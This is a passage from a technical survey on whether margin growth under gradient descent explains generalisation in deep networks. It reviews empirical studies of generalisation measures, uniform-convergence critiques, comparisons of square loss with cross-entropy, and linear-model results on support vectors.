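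They scored over 40 measures by how well each ranked the networks by generalisation gap. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Because a measure can have a high τ by tracking a single influential setting, they also computed Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in one setting and averages the results over the seven settings. A measure that tracked only depth would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

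They used the 10th percentile of the margins over the training set, because the smallest margin can depend on a single odd example. The second row of the table is then close to the inverse of the normalised margin in the theorems.

| Measure (smaller should mean a smaller gap) | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Product norm ρ divided by margin | −0.295 | 0.130 |
| Product norm ρ alone | −0.297 | 0.117 |
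| ρ divided by margin, adjusted for depth | 0.391 | 0.381 |
| ρ alone, adjusted for depth | 0.418 | 0.378 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 0.374 | 0.305 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The inverse normalised margin ranked only about 35% of all pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, mainly because deeper networks had smaller gaps in this collection even though each extra layer adds a factor to ρ. The correlation between this measure and the gap was −0.907 among networks that differed only in depth, and −0.291 among those that differed only in dropout. It was positive among networks that differed only in weight decay (0.739), step size (0.579) or batch size (0.513), so in these comparisons larger normalised margins did go with smaller gaps. The depth-adjusted version ranked about 70% of pairs correctly.

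The margin contributed almost nothing to this apparently moderate support for the margin account. The product norm alone did as well as the product norm divided by the margin, with or without the adjustment for depth. The 10th-percentile margin alone had a correlation of only 0.12 in magnitude, and its direction is unclear because the paper's main table and full table give opposite signs. The stopping rule is one likely reason, since networks with the same cross-entropy have similar output margins, so most of the variation in the normalised margin comes from the size of the weights.

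The stopping rule also ended training before the theorems apply. Lyu and Li's result applies once the total loss over the training set is below about 0.7, but an average loss of 0.01 over 50,000 images gives a total of 500. The study therefore tests whether normalised margins predict the gap at a practical stopping point, and provides little evidence about the margins that much longer training would produce.

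Spectral complexity ranked networks in the wrong direction for all seven settings. The 2017 experiment had shown that it distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels, but that difference is much larger than the difference between two reasonable ways of training on true labels. The best measure, a form of sharpness, ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. It depends on how much a network's weights can change, relative to their size, before its training error reaches 10%, and it has no direct connection to output margins.

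### Failures hidden by averages

Averages like these can hide complete failures, as the result for depth shows. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued that a theory should make reasonable predictions in every setting it is meant to cover. For *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, they trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, step sizes and training-set sizes. They then scored 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, judging each measure by its worst case instead of its average.

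Each measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of setting. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, and measures based on norms did better than the others when the step size changed. All the measures did poorly when width or depth changed.

A measure can fail this demanding standard and still be useful within a narrower range. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope, and they use support vector machines to show how a measure can predict test error in some settings and fail in others. A bound on a support vector machine's test error can depend on the length of its weight vector. That length may predict test error well across datasets, because harder data require longer weight vectors. But doubling the weights after training changes no prediction. The length reflects how hard the data are without itself causing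 the error, so a bound that works for this reason can fail once something else changes the length.

Zhang and Louis found the same weakness in modern networks in 2025. They trained the 50-layer residual network on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images, and changed only the optimiser or the step size. Test error hardly moved, but the path norm changed enormously:

- With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, it started at around 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew.
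- With Adam at the same step size, it was near 0.1 and did not change in a consistent direction.
- With Adam at a tenth of that step size, it was back at 10⁵ to 10⁶ and then fell by four orders of magnitude.

Dividing by the margin did not fix this. In another test, with 10,000 training images and a growing share of corrupted labels, a tenfold change in Adam's step size changed whether the path norm rose or fell as corruption increased.

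Normalisation layers cause part of the trouble. Zhang and Louis proved that, when the scale of the weights does not affect the output, two training schedules can produce identical functions at every step while the weights of one grow exponentially relative to those of the other. A measure based on weight size then changes without limit although test error stays the same. The 2019 study had reduced this problem by merging the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before computing any measures.

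The unnormalised margin was more stable. With the step size fixed at 0.01, it grew quickly early in training and then levelled off under both optimisers. But the theory concerns the normalised margin, so this stability does little to support it. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) still includes 10th-percentile margins, with and without norms, among its candidate measures, and extends the comparison to test inputs from a different distribution than the training inputs.

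### Bounds that grow with the training set

Bounds should get tighter as the training set grows, because test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that bounds based on the size of the weights can loosen instead. The product-norm bound, for example, divides ρ by √n, where n is the number of training examples, but fitting more examples usually takes larger weights. In a five-layer network, if each tenfold increase in data raises every layer's norm by 26% at the same margin, ρ rises by a factor of about 3.2. Since √n rises by about the same factor, the bound doesn't improve, and if the norms grow any faster, it gets worse.

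This doesn't happen in every experiment. Most of the measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested correctly predicted the effect of more data, and the outcome in Zhang and Louis's runs depended on the optimiser.

Nagarajan and Kolter also gave a theoretical argument against the margin bounds that applies whatever norms are used. The bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means proving that training and test performance are close for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed problems in which this approach fails even when the class is restricted to the functions that gradient descent actually produces.

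A simplified version of their linear example shows why. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to the label (+1 or −1), and a million coordinates of random noise whose squares add up to about 200. There are 100 training examples. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights, on the exponential loss, moves w in the direction of y₁x₁ + … + y₁₀₀x₁₀₀. Taking w equal to this sum gives three kinds of margin:

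| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 100 | 200 | about 300 |
| New example | 100 | about 0 | about 100 |
| Training example with its noise reversed in sign | 100 | −200 | about −100 |

The noise in a training example is part of w, so it adds to that example's margin. The noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to w and changes the margin by only about 2 in either direction, so the classifier makes almost no errors on new data. The classifier is also very close to the maximum-margin classifier, because it almost satisfies the KKT conditions: it is a sum of the training examples with equal positive coefficients, and they all have nearly the same margin.

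Now suppose we reverse the noise in all 100 training examples. The reversed set is as likely as the original. A classifier trained on it also makes practically no errors on new data, but it misclassifies every example in the original set. So for almost any training set, the class of functions that gradient descent can produce contains one with a test error near 0 and a training error of 100%. A guarantee that covers the whole class must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 1 between training and test error, which is too large to give a useful bound on the test error of the classifier that training returned.

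No choice of the margin threshold γ makes the margin bound informative. If γ is 100 or less, the classifier trained on the reversed set has a ramp loss of 1 on every original example and practically 0 on new ones, so the bound must allow for a difference of 1. A larger γ reduces this difference to 100/γ, but the margins of new examples are then below γ, which raises their ramp loss to 1 − 100/γ, and the bound must cover that loss too. The best compromise is γ = 200, where the bound is still at least 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

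This is a strong result about a method of proof, but it is not evidence against large margins, since the nearly maximum-margin classifier in the example predicts almost perfectly. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* states that the result does not rule out useful bounds of this kind for gradient descent with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable in general, but can still fail to explain why one algorithm performs well on one distribution. This necessity therefore does not refute the argument against uniform convergence bounds, which remains a serious obstacle to completing the margin account with the bounds it started from. A proof that gradient descent reaches the maximum margin, combined with a bound of this type, need not yield any guarantee.

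### Networks found without gradient descent

Zhang and Louis did find one bound that performed well. It correctly ordered MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty, and it rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. The bound depends on the probability that randomly drawn weights give a network that fits the training set. The higher this probability, the lower the bound on test error. They computed it with a Gaussian process, a simplified stand-in for the network that does not learn new features. The bound also leaves out the optimiser. If it captures the main reason for good generalisation, then gradient descent's path, and any margin growth along it, matters less than the margin explanation implies.

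Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested that possibility in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). Their simplest method draws all of a network's weights at random, and repeats this until the network classifies every training example correctly. They also used a pattern search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that help, without computing gradients. On small training sets, networks found in these ways were about as accurate on test data as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

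Random drawing has none of the dynamics described in the previous sections. Nothing makes the weights grow, and the search stops at the first network that fits. So on these tasks, the implicit bias of gradient descent is not necessary for good generalisation. Margins might still matter, because the random networks that fit the data could have fairly large margins. But those margins would come from the architecture and the range of the random weights, so gradient descent would explain little of the generalisation.

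The main objection to testing randomly drawn networks is that the method works only with small training sets. If a random network assigned each example to one of two classes by an independent coin toss, finding a network that fits 10 examples would take about 1,000 draws, 30 examples would take about a billion, and 100 would take about 10³⁰. Real networks favour simple patterns, so the actual numbers are smaller, but random drawing is still infeasible for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With only a few training examples, every method makes many errors on new data, and any advantage of gradient descent that appears only with more data would not show up.

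Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, later found that gradient descent affects generalisation even with few examples. They compared random and trained networks that all had zero training error. Making networks wider improved generalisation, which they attributed to stochastic gradient descent rather than the architecture. Making networks deeper worsened generalisation for random and trained networks alike. The result for width matters most here, because the original puzzle was why networks with far more weights than examples predict well. It suggests that gradient descent helps such networks generalise, but does not establish that it does so by increasing the margin.

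## Networks trained with the square loss do about as well

Changing the loss function is a more direct test of the margin account than replacing gradient descent with a random search, because the network, the data and the training method can stay the same. Under the square loss, gradient descent no longer pushes the margins up once the network fits its targets. If continued margin growth were the main reason classifiers predict well, networks trained with the square loss should do clearly worse than those trained with cross-entropy. In most comparisons, the two are within about one percentage point of each other in accuracy.

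### Hui and Belkin's comparison

In June 2020, Hui and Belkin published the widest comparison, *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, which replaced cross-entropy with the square loss in standard networks for language, speech and vision. They used architectures and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the batch size) that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, and averaged each result over five random seeds.

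Hui and Belkin count 28 tasks and report that the square loss did as well or better on 22. Their accuracy and error tables list 27 results, not counting a second measure for ImageNet. The square loss was better on 17 of these, equal on 5 and worse on 5. On 24 of the 27, the two losses gave results within one percentage point of each other. The table includes some of the largest differences in each direction.

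| Task and network | Square loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (accuracy) | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet (accuracy) | 74.6% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network (accuracy) | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Matching sentences by meaning, LSTM with convolutions (accuracy) | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Predicting characters of Wikipedia text, Transformer-XL (accuracy) | 76.7% | 77.5% |
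| Librispeech audiobooks, recurrent network (word error) | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| Librispeech audiobooks, Transformer (word error) | 9.4% | 9.2% |

Cross-entropy's advantage with EfficientNet is real, because accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between seeds. Hui and Belkin suspected that the smaller differences on vision tasks depended on tuning.

They had to make three adjustments for the square loss. One was to remove the softmax, the final step that converts a network's outputs into probabilities, because it seemed to hinder training. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) suggests why. In its simplified model with K classes, a network trained with the square loss and a softmax learns at K/(K − 1) × p(1 − p) times the speed of one trained with cross-entropy, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. At the start p is 1/K, so this factor is also 1/K, and with 1,000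 classes learning begins 1,000 times more slowly.

They also changed the step size on some tasks, and rescaled the loss on most tasks with 42 or more classes. With one output per class, the usual targets are 1 for the correct class c and 0 for the others. The rescaled loss for C classes is

(1/C) × [ k(f_c − M)² + the sum of the other outputs squared ].

On ImageNet and Librispeech, the correct output had a target of M = 30, and its squared error counted k = 15 times as much as that of any other output. The Wikipedia task had 204 classes, but its loss was not rescaled, which may be why the square loss did worse there.

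Hui and Belkin stopped each cross-entropy run when validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs. They trained with the square loss under the same rule, and then again for as many epochs as cross-entropy had needed. With equal epochs, the square loss still matched or beat cross-entropy on 20 of the 27 results. With the square loss, the recurrent network on Librispeech had a word error of 10.3% after the 20 epochs that cross-entropy had needed, and 9.8% after 30.

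These results are not fully independent. For two of the speech datasets, the word and character error rates came from the same trained model. Six of the language results used BERT, a network already trained on large amounts of text with cross-entropy. On the TIMIT speech dataset, Hui and Belkin replaced only part of the original loss with the square loss and kept a component that takes the negative logarithm of a transcript's probability. Without the BERT and TIMIT results, the square loss equals or beats cross-entropy on 14 of the remaining 19, which still supports the claim that it does about as well.

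### Other comparisons

*Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) reports 34 results, which cover most of the earlier tasks. The square loss does at least as well as cross-entropy on 23 of the 34 results, but cross-entropy does better on 7 of the 11 vision results. For the recurrent network on Librispeech, the word error rate is 8.0% with the square loss and 8.2% with cross-entropy, a gap of 0.2 points compared with 0.8 in the earlier results. The size of any one difference therefore deserves little weight.

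The squentropy loss adds the average squared output of the wrong classes to cross-entropy. The correct class's output can still grow without limit, but the added term pulls the wrong classes' outputs toward zero. Squentropy was best or tied for best on 24 of the 34 results, so removing the incentive for unbounded outputs on the wrong classes did not generally hurt performance.

A more carefully tuned comparison on ImageNet also found almost no difference in accuracy between the square loss and cross-entropy. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each of nine losses or regularisers. They tuned each loss's settings and stopping time on held-out images. The square loss reached 77.2% and cross-entropy 77.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other seven all beat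 cross-entropy by a statistically significant amount.

The square loss matches cross-entropy on the task used for training, but it produces different features, which can be much worse for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues measured how tightly the last hidden layer groups images of the same class, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value was 0.845 for the square loss and 0.349 for cross-entropy. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on that layer to recognise car models. Accuracy was 60.3% for the networks trained with cross-entropy and 15.3% for those trained with the square loss. Retraining all the weights for each new task almost removed the difference, with average accuracies of 86.2% and 85.6% over eight datasets.

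The square loss can also fail when there are many classes. Demirkaya, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Loss Functions in Multiclass Classification*, trained a wide residual network with 36.5 million weights on CIFAR-100. On 25 of the 100 classes, the network fitted the training data perfectly with either the square loss or cross-entropy, although cross-entropy gave better test accuracy. When they used all 100 classes, test accuracy with the square loss stayed below 20%, even after an extensive search for a good step size.

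Demirkaya and colleagues attribute this to the number of conditions each loss imposes. The square loss requires a specific value from every output on every example, which gives five million equations for 50,000 images and 100 classes. Cross-entropy only requires the correct output to exceed the others by enough. When they gave errors in the correct output about ten times the usual weight, test accuracy rose to around 65%, much closer to that of cross-entropy. The failure was in optimisation, since the network couldn't fit even its training data, so it provides little evidence about how well a network predicts once it has fitted them.

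*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also avoids the failure by changing the targets, representing the classes by points equally far apart on a sphere. Averaged over five runs, the two losses gave similar results, and each did better on one type of network.

| Dataset and network | Square loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
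| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.04% | 95.15% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 95.02% | 93.94% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.91% | 79.82% |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 79.65% | 77.89% |

Hu and colleagues also tested robustness, which Lyu and Li had found to improve as training enlarged the margins. They tried to cause mistakes by changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range. Under one common attack, ResNet-18 kept 30.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with the square loss, compared with 8.8% for cross-entropy. Under a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy fell to 4.1% and 2.7%, so most of the apparent advantage came from the weakness of the first attack. Still, the networks trained with the square loss were no less robust, even though that loss does not make margins grow endlessly.

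A recent comparison adds little evidence. Ye, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Conditional Mutual Information Surrogate Loss for Deep Neural Classifiers*, trained four residual networks on CIFAR-100 with three seeds each. Compared with cross-entropy, the square loss was 0.3 points less accurate on the smallest network and 0.2 to 0.35 points more accurate on the others. But three of the four accuracies reported for the square loss are identical to those for squentropy, which suggests a copying error in the table.

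### Why the margin mechanism is missing

Under the exponential loss, gradient descent pushes an example's margin m upward with strength e^(−m), which is positive at every margin. Under the square loss (1 − m)², the strength is 2(1 − m), which is zero at the target margin of 1 and negative above it. The downward push at a margin of 3 is therefore twice as strong as the upward push at a margin of 0.

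The two losses also differ in curvature. The second derivative of the exponential loss is e^(−m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. The second derivative of the square loss is always 2, so near an exact fit the loss holds the outputs at their targets. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) derives the corresponding result for many classes, and found in training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that curvature collapsed under cross-entropy but not under the square loss.

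The two label-multiplied points used earlier, z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (3, 1), show what this can do to the margin. For weights (w₁, w₂), the total square loss is

(1 − w₁)² + (1 − 3w₁ − w₂)².

The square loss is zero only at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2. Both examples then have a margin of 1, but the weights have length √5, so the normalised margin is 0.447. The direction (1, 0), which training with the exponential loss approaches, has a normalised margin of 1. On a new example whose label-multiplied input is (1, 1), the maximum-margin classifier is correct and the square-loss classifier is wrong.

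The path of gradient flow from zero weights is more surprising than its endpoint:

| Time | w₁ | w₂ | Square loss | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.449 | 0.985 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | −0.004 | 0.399 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.47 | −0.24 | 0.309 | 0.887 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −1.66 | 0.011 | 0.475 |
| Limit | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.447 |

After 0.3 units of time, the weights point almost exactly in the maximum-margin direction. z₁ then has a margin of 0.39, well below its target, while z₂ has overshot with a margin of 1.18. Gradient flow keeps raising w₁ to bring z₁ up to its target, and lowers w₂ to bring z₂ back down. The loss falls throughout, but the normalised margin drops by more than half, whereas under the exponential loss it keeps rising towards 1.

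This example is unfavourable to the square loss because it has exactly as many weights as training examples. Only one setting of the weights fits the targets, and test error often peaks at this point in the double-descent pattern described earlier. With more weights than examples, many settings fit exactly, all with zero square loss. If each input has a third coordinate that is zero for both training examples, for example, the weights (1, −2, c) have zero loss for every c. Their normalised margin is 0.447 when c is 0 and 0.183 when c is 5, but gradient descent leaves the third weight at its starting value.

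Poggio and Liao explain that in deep homogeneous networks, too, the square loss is the same for every exact fit, whatever its normalised margin. An exact fit gives every training example a margin of 1, and therefore a normalised margin of 1/ρ, where ρ is the product of the layer norms. Two networks with ρ equal to 4 and 40 can both have zero loss, although their normalised margins are 0.25 and 0.025. If training reaches the network with the smaller ρ, the cause must be the starting weights, the path of training or an added penalty.

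The larger targets that Hui and Belkin used do not restore the margin mechanism. A target of 30 lets the outputs grow larger than a target of 1 does, but they still stop growing at a finite size.

### What the square-loss results imply

Poggio and Liao concluded in January 2021 that margin growth under exponential-type losses "cannot explain the good empirical results" obtained with the square loss. Less than a year earlier, Poggio's group had presented that growth as the solution to the generalisation puzzle.

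Networks trained with the square loss can generalise well, so endless margin growth is not necessary for good generalisation. The growth may still occur and help under cross-entropy, since gradient descent might control complexity differently under the two losses.

But if the two losses generalise through separate mechanisms, those mechanisms would have to produce nearly the same accuracy across very different networks and kinds of data. A shared cause seems more likely, such as the architecture, the structure of the data or some feature of gradient descent that doesn't depend on the tail of the loss. If so, margin growth under cross-entropy might add little to accuracy. This argument is only suggestive, because Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with the two losses can reach similar accuracy with very different features.

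Large margins could also be the shared cause, if training with the square loss produces them in a different way. In a linear model, gradient descent on the square loss, started from zero, converges to a weighted sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. If this solution fits every target, all the margins equal 1. If the coefficients in the sum are also nonnegative, the solution meets the KKT conditions given earlier for the maximum-margin classifier, so both losses lead to the same direction.

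In the two-point example the solution is 7z₁ − 2z₂, which differs from the maximum-margin classifier because of its negative coefficient. Hui and Belkin cite a proof by Muthukumar and colleagues that the square loss and the hinge loss give the same classifier in certain settings with many more weights than examples. So the square-loss results count against a particular explanation of how margins become large, but not against the idea that large margins help. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) is one of several later theoretical works that look for conditions that explain the square loss's good results.

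### Could weight decay, normalisation or momentum explain the results?

One reply is that other parts of the training procedure controlled complexity when the square loss did not. Weight decay can do this. In the two-point example, adding λ‖w‖² to the square loss raises the final normalised margin from 0.447 to 0.46 when λ is 0.01 and to 0.98 when λ is 1. At λ = 2, the solution is (1/3, 0), which points exactly in the maximum-margin direction. The penalty stops z₁ from reaching its target, so w₂ no longer has to become negative to keep z₂ from exceeding its own.

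Hui and Belkin's list of regularisers shows both batch normalisation and weight decay only for the two ImageNet networks, although Poggio and Liao wrote that Hui and Belkin had used them. The list may be incomplete, because wide residual networks normally contain batch normalisation and transformers contain a similar technique, layer normalisation. The clearest counterexample is the LSTM with convolutions, for which the list shows no weight decay, batch normalisation or dropout. The square loss was 3.8 points better on one of that network's three tasks, equal on another and 0.1 points worse on the third.

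The weight decay used in some of these experiments does not support the margin explanation either. Hui and Belkin kept settings such as weight decay the same for both losses, and Ye and colleagues used the same weight decay and momentum for every loss they compared. With a fixed amount of weight decay, the best weights are finite under cross-entropy too, so the limit of infinite weights no longer describes training. If weight decay explains the good results with the square loss, it is an obvious candidate to explain those with cross-entropy too.

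Momentum is less promising as an explanation. In the two-point example, any method, with or without momentum, that brings the square loss to zero ends at (1, −2). In a linear model with many exact fits, gradient descent with ordinary momentum, started from zero, only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If it converges to an exact fit, it therefore reaches the same minimum-norm fit as plain gradient descent. In deep networks, momentum could change which solution training reaches, but none of these comparisons separates its effect from that of the loss.

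### The cross-entropy runs stopped far from the limit

A stronger reply is that Hui and Belkin trained their cross-entropy networks too briefly for them to benefit from margin maximisation. They stopped cross-entropy training when validation accuracy levelled off, and most of their BERT runs lasted only three epochs. Poggio and Liao acknowledged that margin growth under the exponential loss can need "very long times and unreasonably high precision" to matter in practice.

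The training accuracies support this reply. Only the two CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% training accuracy. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 80.5% with cross-entropy and 77.7% with the square loss. The cross-entropy network therefore misclassified about 250,000 training images, but Lyu and Li's theorem applies only after the network classifies every training example correctly.

Most of these experiments therefore do not compare a network near its maximum margin with one that lacks the mechanism, so they cannot refute the theorems about long training. But the reply also weakens the margin account of practical results, because if cross-entropy training stopped before the training data were separated, the margin growth the theorems describe cannot explain why those networks predicted well either. Cross-entropy may have raised many margins before that point, but the square loss also raises margins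 until they reach their targets.

A fairer test of the mechanism would continue cross-entropy training long after separation and then compare the two losses. Lyu and Li did the long training but not the comparison. In their runs, the normalised margin kept growing but test accuracy did not improve, so there is little reason to expect that longer training would have given cross-entropy a clear lead.

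### Dependence on the starting weights

Poggio and Liao also objected that the margin mechanism cannot explain why the outcome of cross-entropy training depends on the starting weights. This objection is strong against the simplest version of the account, in which gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin solution wherever it starts. That version is true for linear classifiers, but Banburski and colleagues found evidence against it for deep networks when they varied the starting weights.

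The objection doesn't contradict the theorems for deep networks, because a deep network can have many KKT points and the starting weights can determine which one training approaches. Training also stops after a finite time, when even a linear classifier can still depend heavily on its starting weights, as in the earlier two-point example.

Both explanations leave open which starting weights lead to good solutions, however, and why the ones that practitioners use are usually among them.

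Linear theory suggests that this problem should be worse for the square loss, because its solution always depends partly on the starting weights, as with the third weight in the example above. In most of Hui and Belkin's tasks, however, accuracy varied less between seeds with the square loss than with cross-entropy. But a new seed draws different starting weights of the same typical size, so their experiment does not test the effect of much larger or smaller starting weights.

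## How training with the square loss can produce large margins

Gradient descent on the square loss can reach a large normalised margin, even though increasing a margin beyond 1 does not reduce the loss. In linear models with enough features, it finds exactly the maximum-margin classifier. In deep networks, small starting weights or weight decay can favour solutions with a small product norm ρ. When such a network fits its targets exactly, a small ρ means a large normalised margin. The linear result is a theorem, but the argument for deep networks relies on several assumptions, and experiments support only part of it.

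### Linear models find the shortest exact fit

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, the gradient of the total square loss is

2(w·x₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + 2(w·xₙ − yₙ)xₙ.

Each step therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose they converge to an exact fit w, and let v be any other exact fit. Both give the same output on every training input, so v − w is perpendicular to all the inputs, and hence to w. By Pythagoras's theorem,

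‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²,

so w is the shortest exact fit, or minimum-norm interpolation. From other starting weights, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to where it began.

A support vector machine solves almost the same problem, but lets margins exceed 1. The two solutions coincide exactly when every training example is a support vector.

The two label-multiplied points used earlier, z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (3, 1), fail this test because the maximum-margin classifier gives z₂ a margin of 3. They can pass it if we add features. Suppose each example has an extra feature equal to c on that example and 0 on the other, so that z₁ = (1, 0, c, 0) and z₂ = (3, 1, 0, c).

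| c² | Square-loss solution | Its normalised margin | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7z₁ − 2z₂ | 0.447 | 1.000 |
| 1 | (8z₁ − z₂)/13 | 1.363 | 1.414 |
| 2 | z₁/3 | 1.732 | 1.732 |
| 4 | (11z₁ + 2z₂)/61 | 2.166 | 2.166 |

A classifier that uses only z₁, scaled to give z₁ a margin of 1, gives z₂ a margin of 3/(1 + c²). When c² is below 2, this margin is above 1, so the square-loss solution has a negative coefficient on z₂ to reduce it to the target. When c² is above 2, the margin is below 1, so the coefficient on z₂ is positive under both losses and the two solutions are the same.

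### When every example becomes a support vector

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, proved that this happens with high probability once a linear model has enough features. In the simplest case, each input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. If

d > 10n ln n + n − 1,

then with probability at least 1 − 2/n, every one of the n training examples is a support vector. Gradient descent then reaches the same direction under the logistic loss and, starting from zero, under the square loss. For 1,000 examples the condition requires about 70,000 features.

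A rough calculation shows where n ln n comes from. Each input has a squared length of about d, while two different inputs have an inner product of size about √d. If w is the sum of the label-multiplied examples, divided by d, each example contributes about 1 to its own margin, and the other examples together contribute a random amount of typical size √(n/d). The largest of n such amounts is about √(2n ln n / d). If d is well above 2n ln n, no example gets a margin of 1 from the others alone, so every example needs a positive coefficient.

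This version of the theorem assumes labels that don't depend on the inputs, which is a poor description of real classification. Muthukumar and colleagues also proved a version that holds for every possible labelling at once and allows features with different variances, but its condition is much stricter. For 1,000 examples and features of equal variance, it requires about 36 billion features.

In simulations, the two solutions coincided well before the stricter condition was met. Muthukumar and colleagues first noticed the effect with 32 regularly spaced points, 10% of them mislabelled, and 16,384 Fourier features (sine and cosine waves of different frequencies). In another simulation, with 529 examples and 12,167 Gaussian features of two different variances, all the examples became support vectors once the variances were close enough, although the theorem did not cover that case.

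*On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) sharpened the conditions. It also proved a partial converse by showing that, with too few features, there is a constant probability that at least one example is not a support vector. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) then showed that these conditions are tight. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) extended the analysis to kernel methods and to features with more structure.

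For these linear models, the square loss gives the same classifier as cross-entropy, so its good results need no separate explanation. But this equivalence doesn't transfer directly to deep networks, whose features change during training. Even for linear models, it doesn't establish whether the shared classifier predicts well.

### The same maximum margin, with good or bad predictions

Muthukumar and colleagues answered that question in a model where a single feature determines the true label. After training, let S be the fraction of that feature's correct weight that the classifier has recovered, and let C be the typical size of the output that all the other features add on a new input. Then

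test error = ½ − (1/π) arctan(S/C),

mean squared error = (1 − S)² + C².

The classification error on new inputs depends only on the ratio of S to C. With S = 0.01 and C = 0.0001, the classifier mislabels only 0.3% of new inputs, even though its mean squared error is 0.98, barely better than the 1 that comes from always predicting zero. A model trained with the square loss can therefore be almost useless at predicting numbers and still classify very accurately.

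They then let the number of features grow with the number of examples, n. One case has n³ features, of which √n are strong, with variance n^b, and the rest have a variance of about 1. The true label is the sign of one strong feature. For any b from 0 up to 1.5, all the training examples become support vectors as n grows, so both losses give the maximum-margin classifier. Its test error falls to zero when b is between 1 and 1.5, but rises to 50%, the error rate of guessing, when b is below 1. Random errors in the training labels don't change either limit, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

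A classifier can have the largest possible margin and still predict no better than chance. Whether it generalises depends on how much the strong features stand out from the many weak ones. If they stand out enough, the smallest weight vector that fits the training labels exactly relies on them, and the weak features fit what is left without much effect on new inputs. Otherwise, the weak features overwhelm the signal.

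Margin bounds do not reflect this difference. With d independent features of variance 1 and d much larger than n, the shortest exact fit has length about √(n/d), so its normalised margin is about √(d/n), which grows with d. But the length of the inputs also grows, as about √d. The complexity term in the linear margin bound given earlier is therefore about 2 for every d, so the bound guarantees nothing.

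Muthukumar and colleagues compared this case with one in which every feature is a noisy copy of the same signal. In both cases, adding features raised the normalised margin, and the margin bounds looked very similar. But test error rose with the number of features in the first case and fell in the second. They called margin bounds "a misleading explanation" for the success of models that fit their data exactly.

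Research on boosting suggested looking at the whole distribution of margins instead of the smallest one, but that doesn't help here because all the training margins are equal. An older type of guarantee, described in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, bounds the test error of a support vector machine when only a small fraction of the training examples are support vectors. It doesn't help either, because here every training example is a support vector.

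### The equation for ρ in a deep network

Poggio and Liao gave the first version of the argument for deep networks, and Xu and colleagues developed it. They concluded that weight decay or small initialisation can favour small-norm solutions. In 2020, by contrast, Poggio's group had conjectured that deep networks trained with the square loss do not converge to minimum-norm solutions.

As before, gᵢ is the margin of example i under the normalised network, so the actual margin is ρgᵢ. The analysis assumes weight normalisation, which keeps every V_k at length 1 and leaves ρ as the only measure of size. With a weight decay of λ on ρ, the average loss is

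J = (1/n) Σ (1 − ρgᵢ)² + λρ² = 1 − 2ρμ + ρ²(M + λ),

where μ is the average of the gᵢ and M is the average of their squares. Under gradient flow, ρ changes at the rate −dJ/dρ, so

dρ/dt = 2μ − 2ρ(M + λ).

If the average margin is positive, ρ grows while it is below μ/(M + λ) and shrinks while it is above. When ρ stops changing,

ρ = μ/(M + λ).

Without weight decay, every gᵢ in an exact fit equals 1/ρ, so the formula reduces to ρ = 1/μ. The exact fit with the smallest ρ therefore has the largest normalised margin.

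Substituting the equilibrium value of ρ into the loss shows which directions the loss favours. Writing σ² = M − μ² for the variance of the gᵢ,

J = (σ² + λ) / (μ² + σ² + λ).

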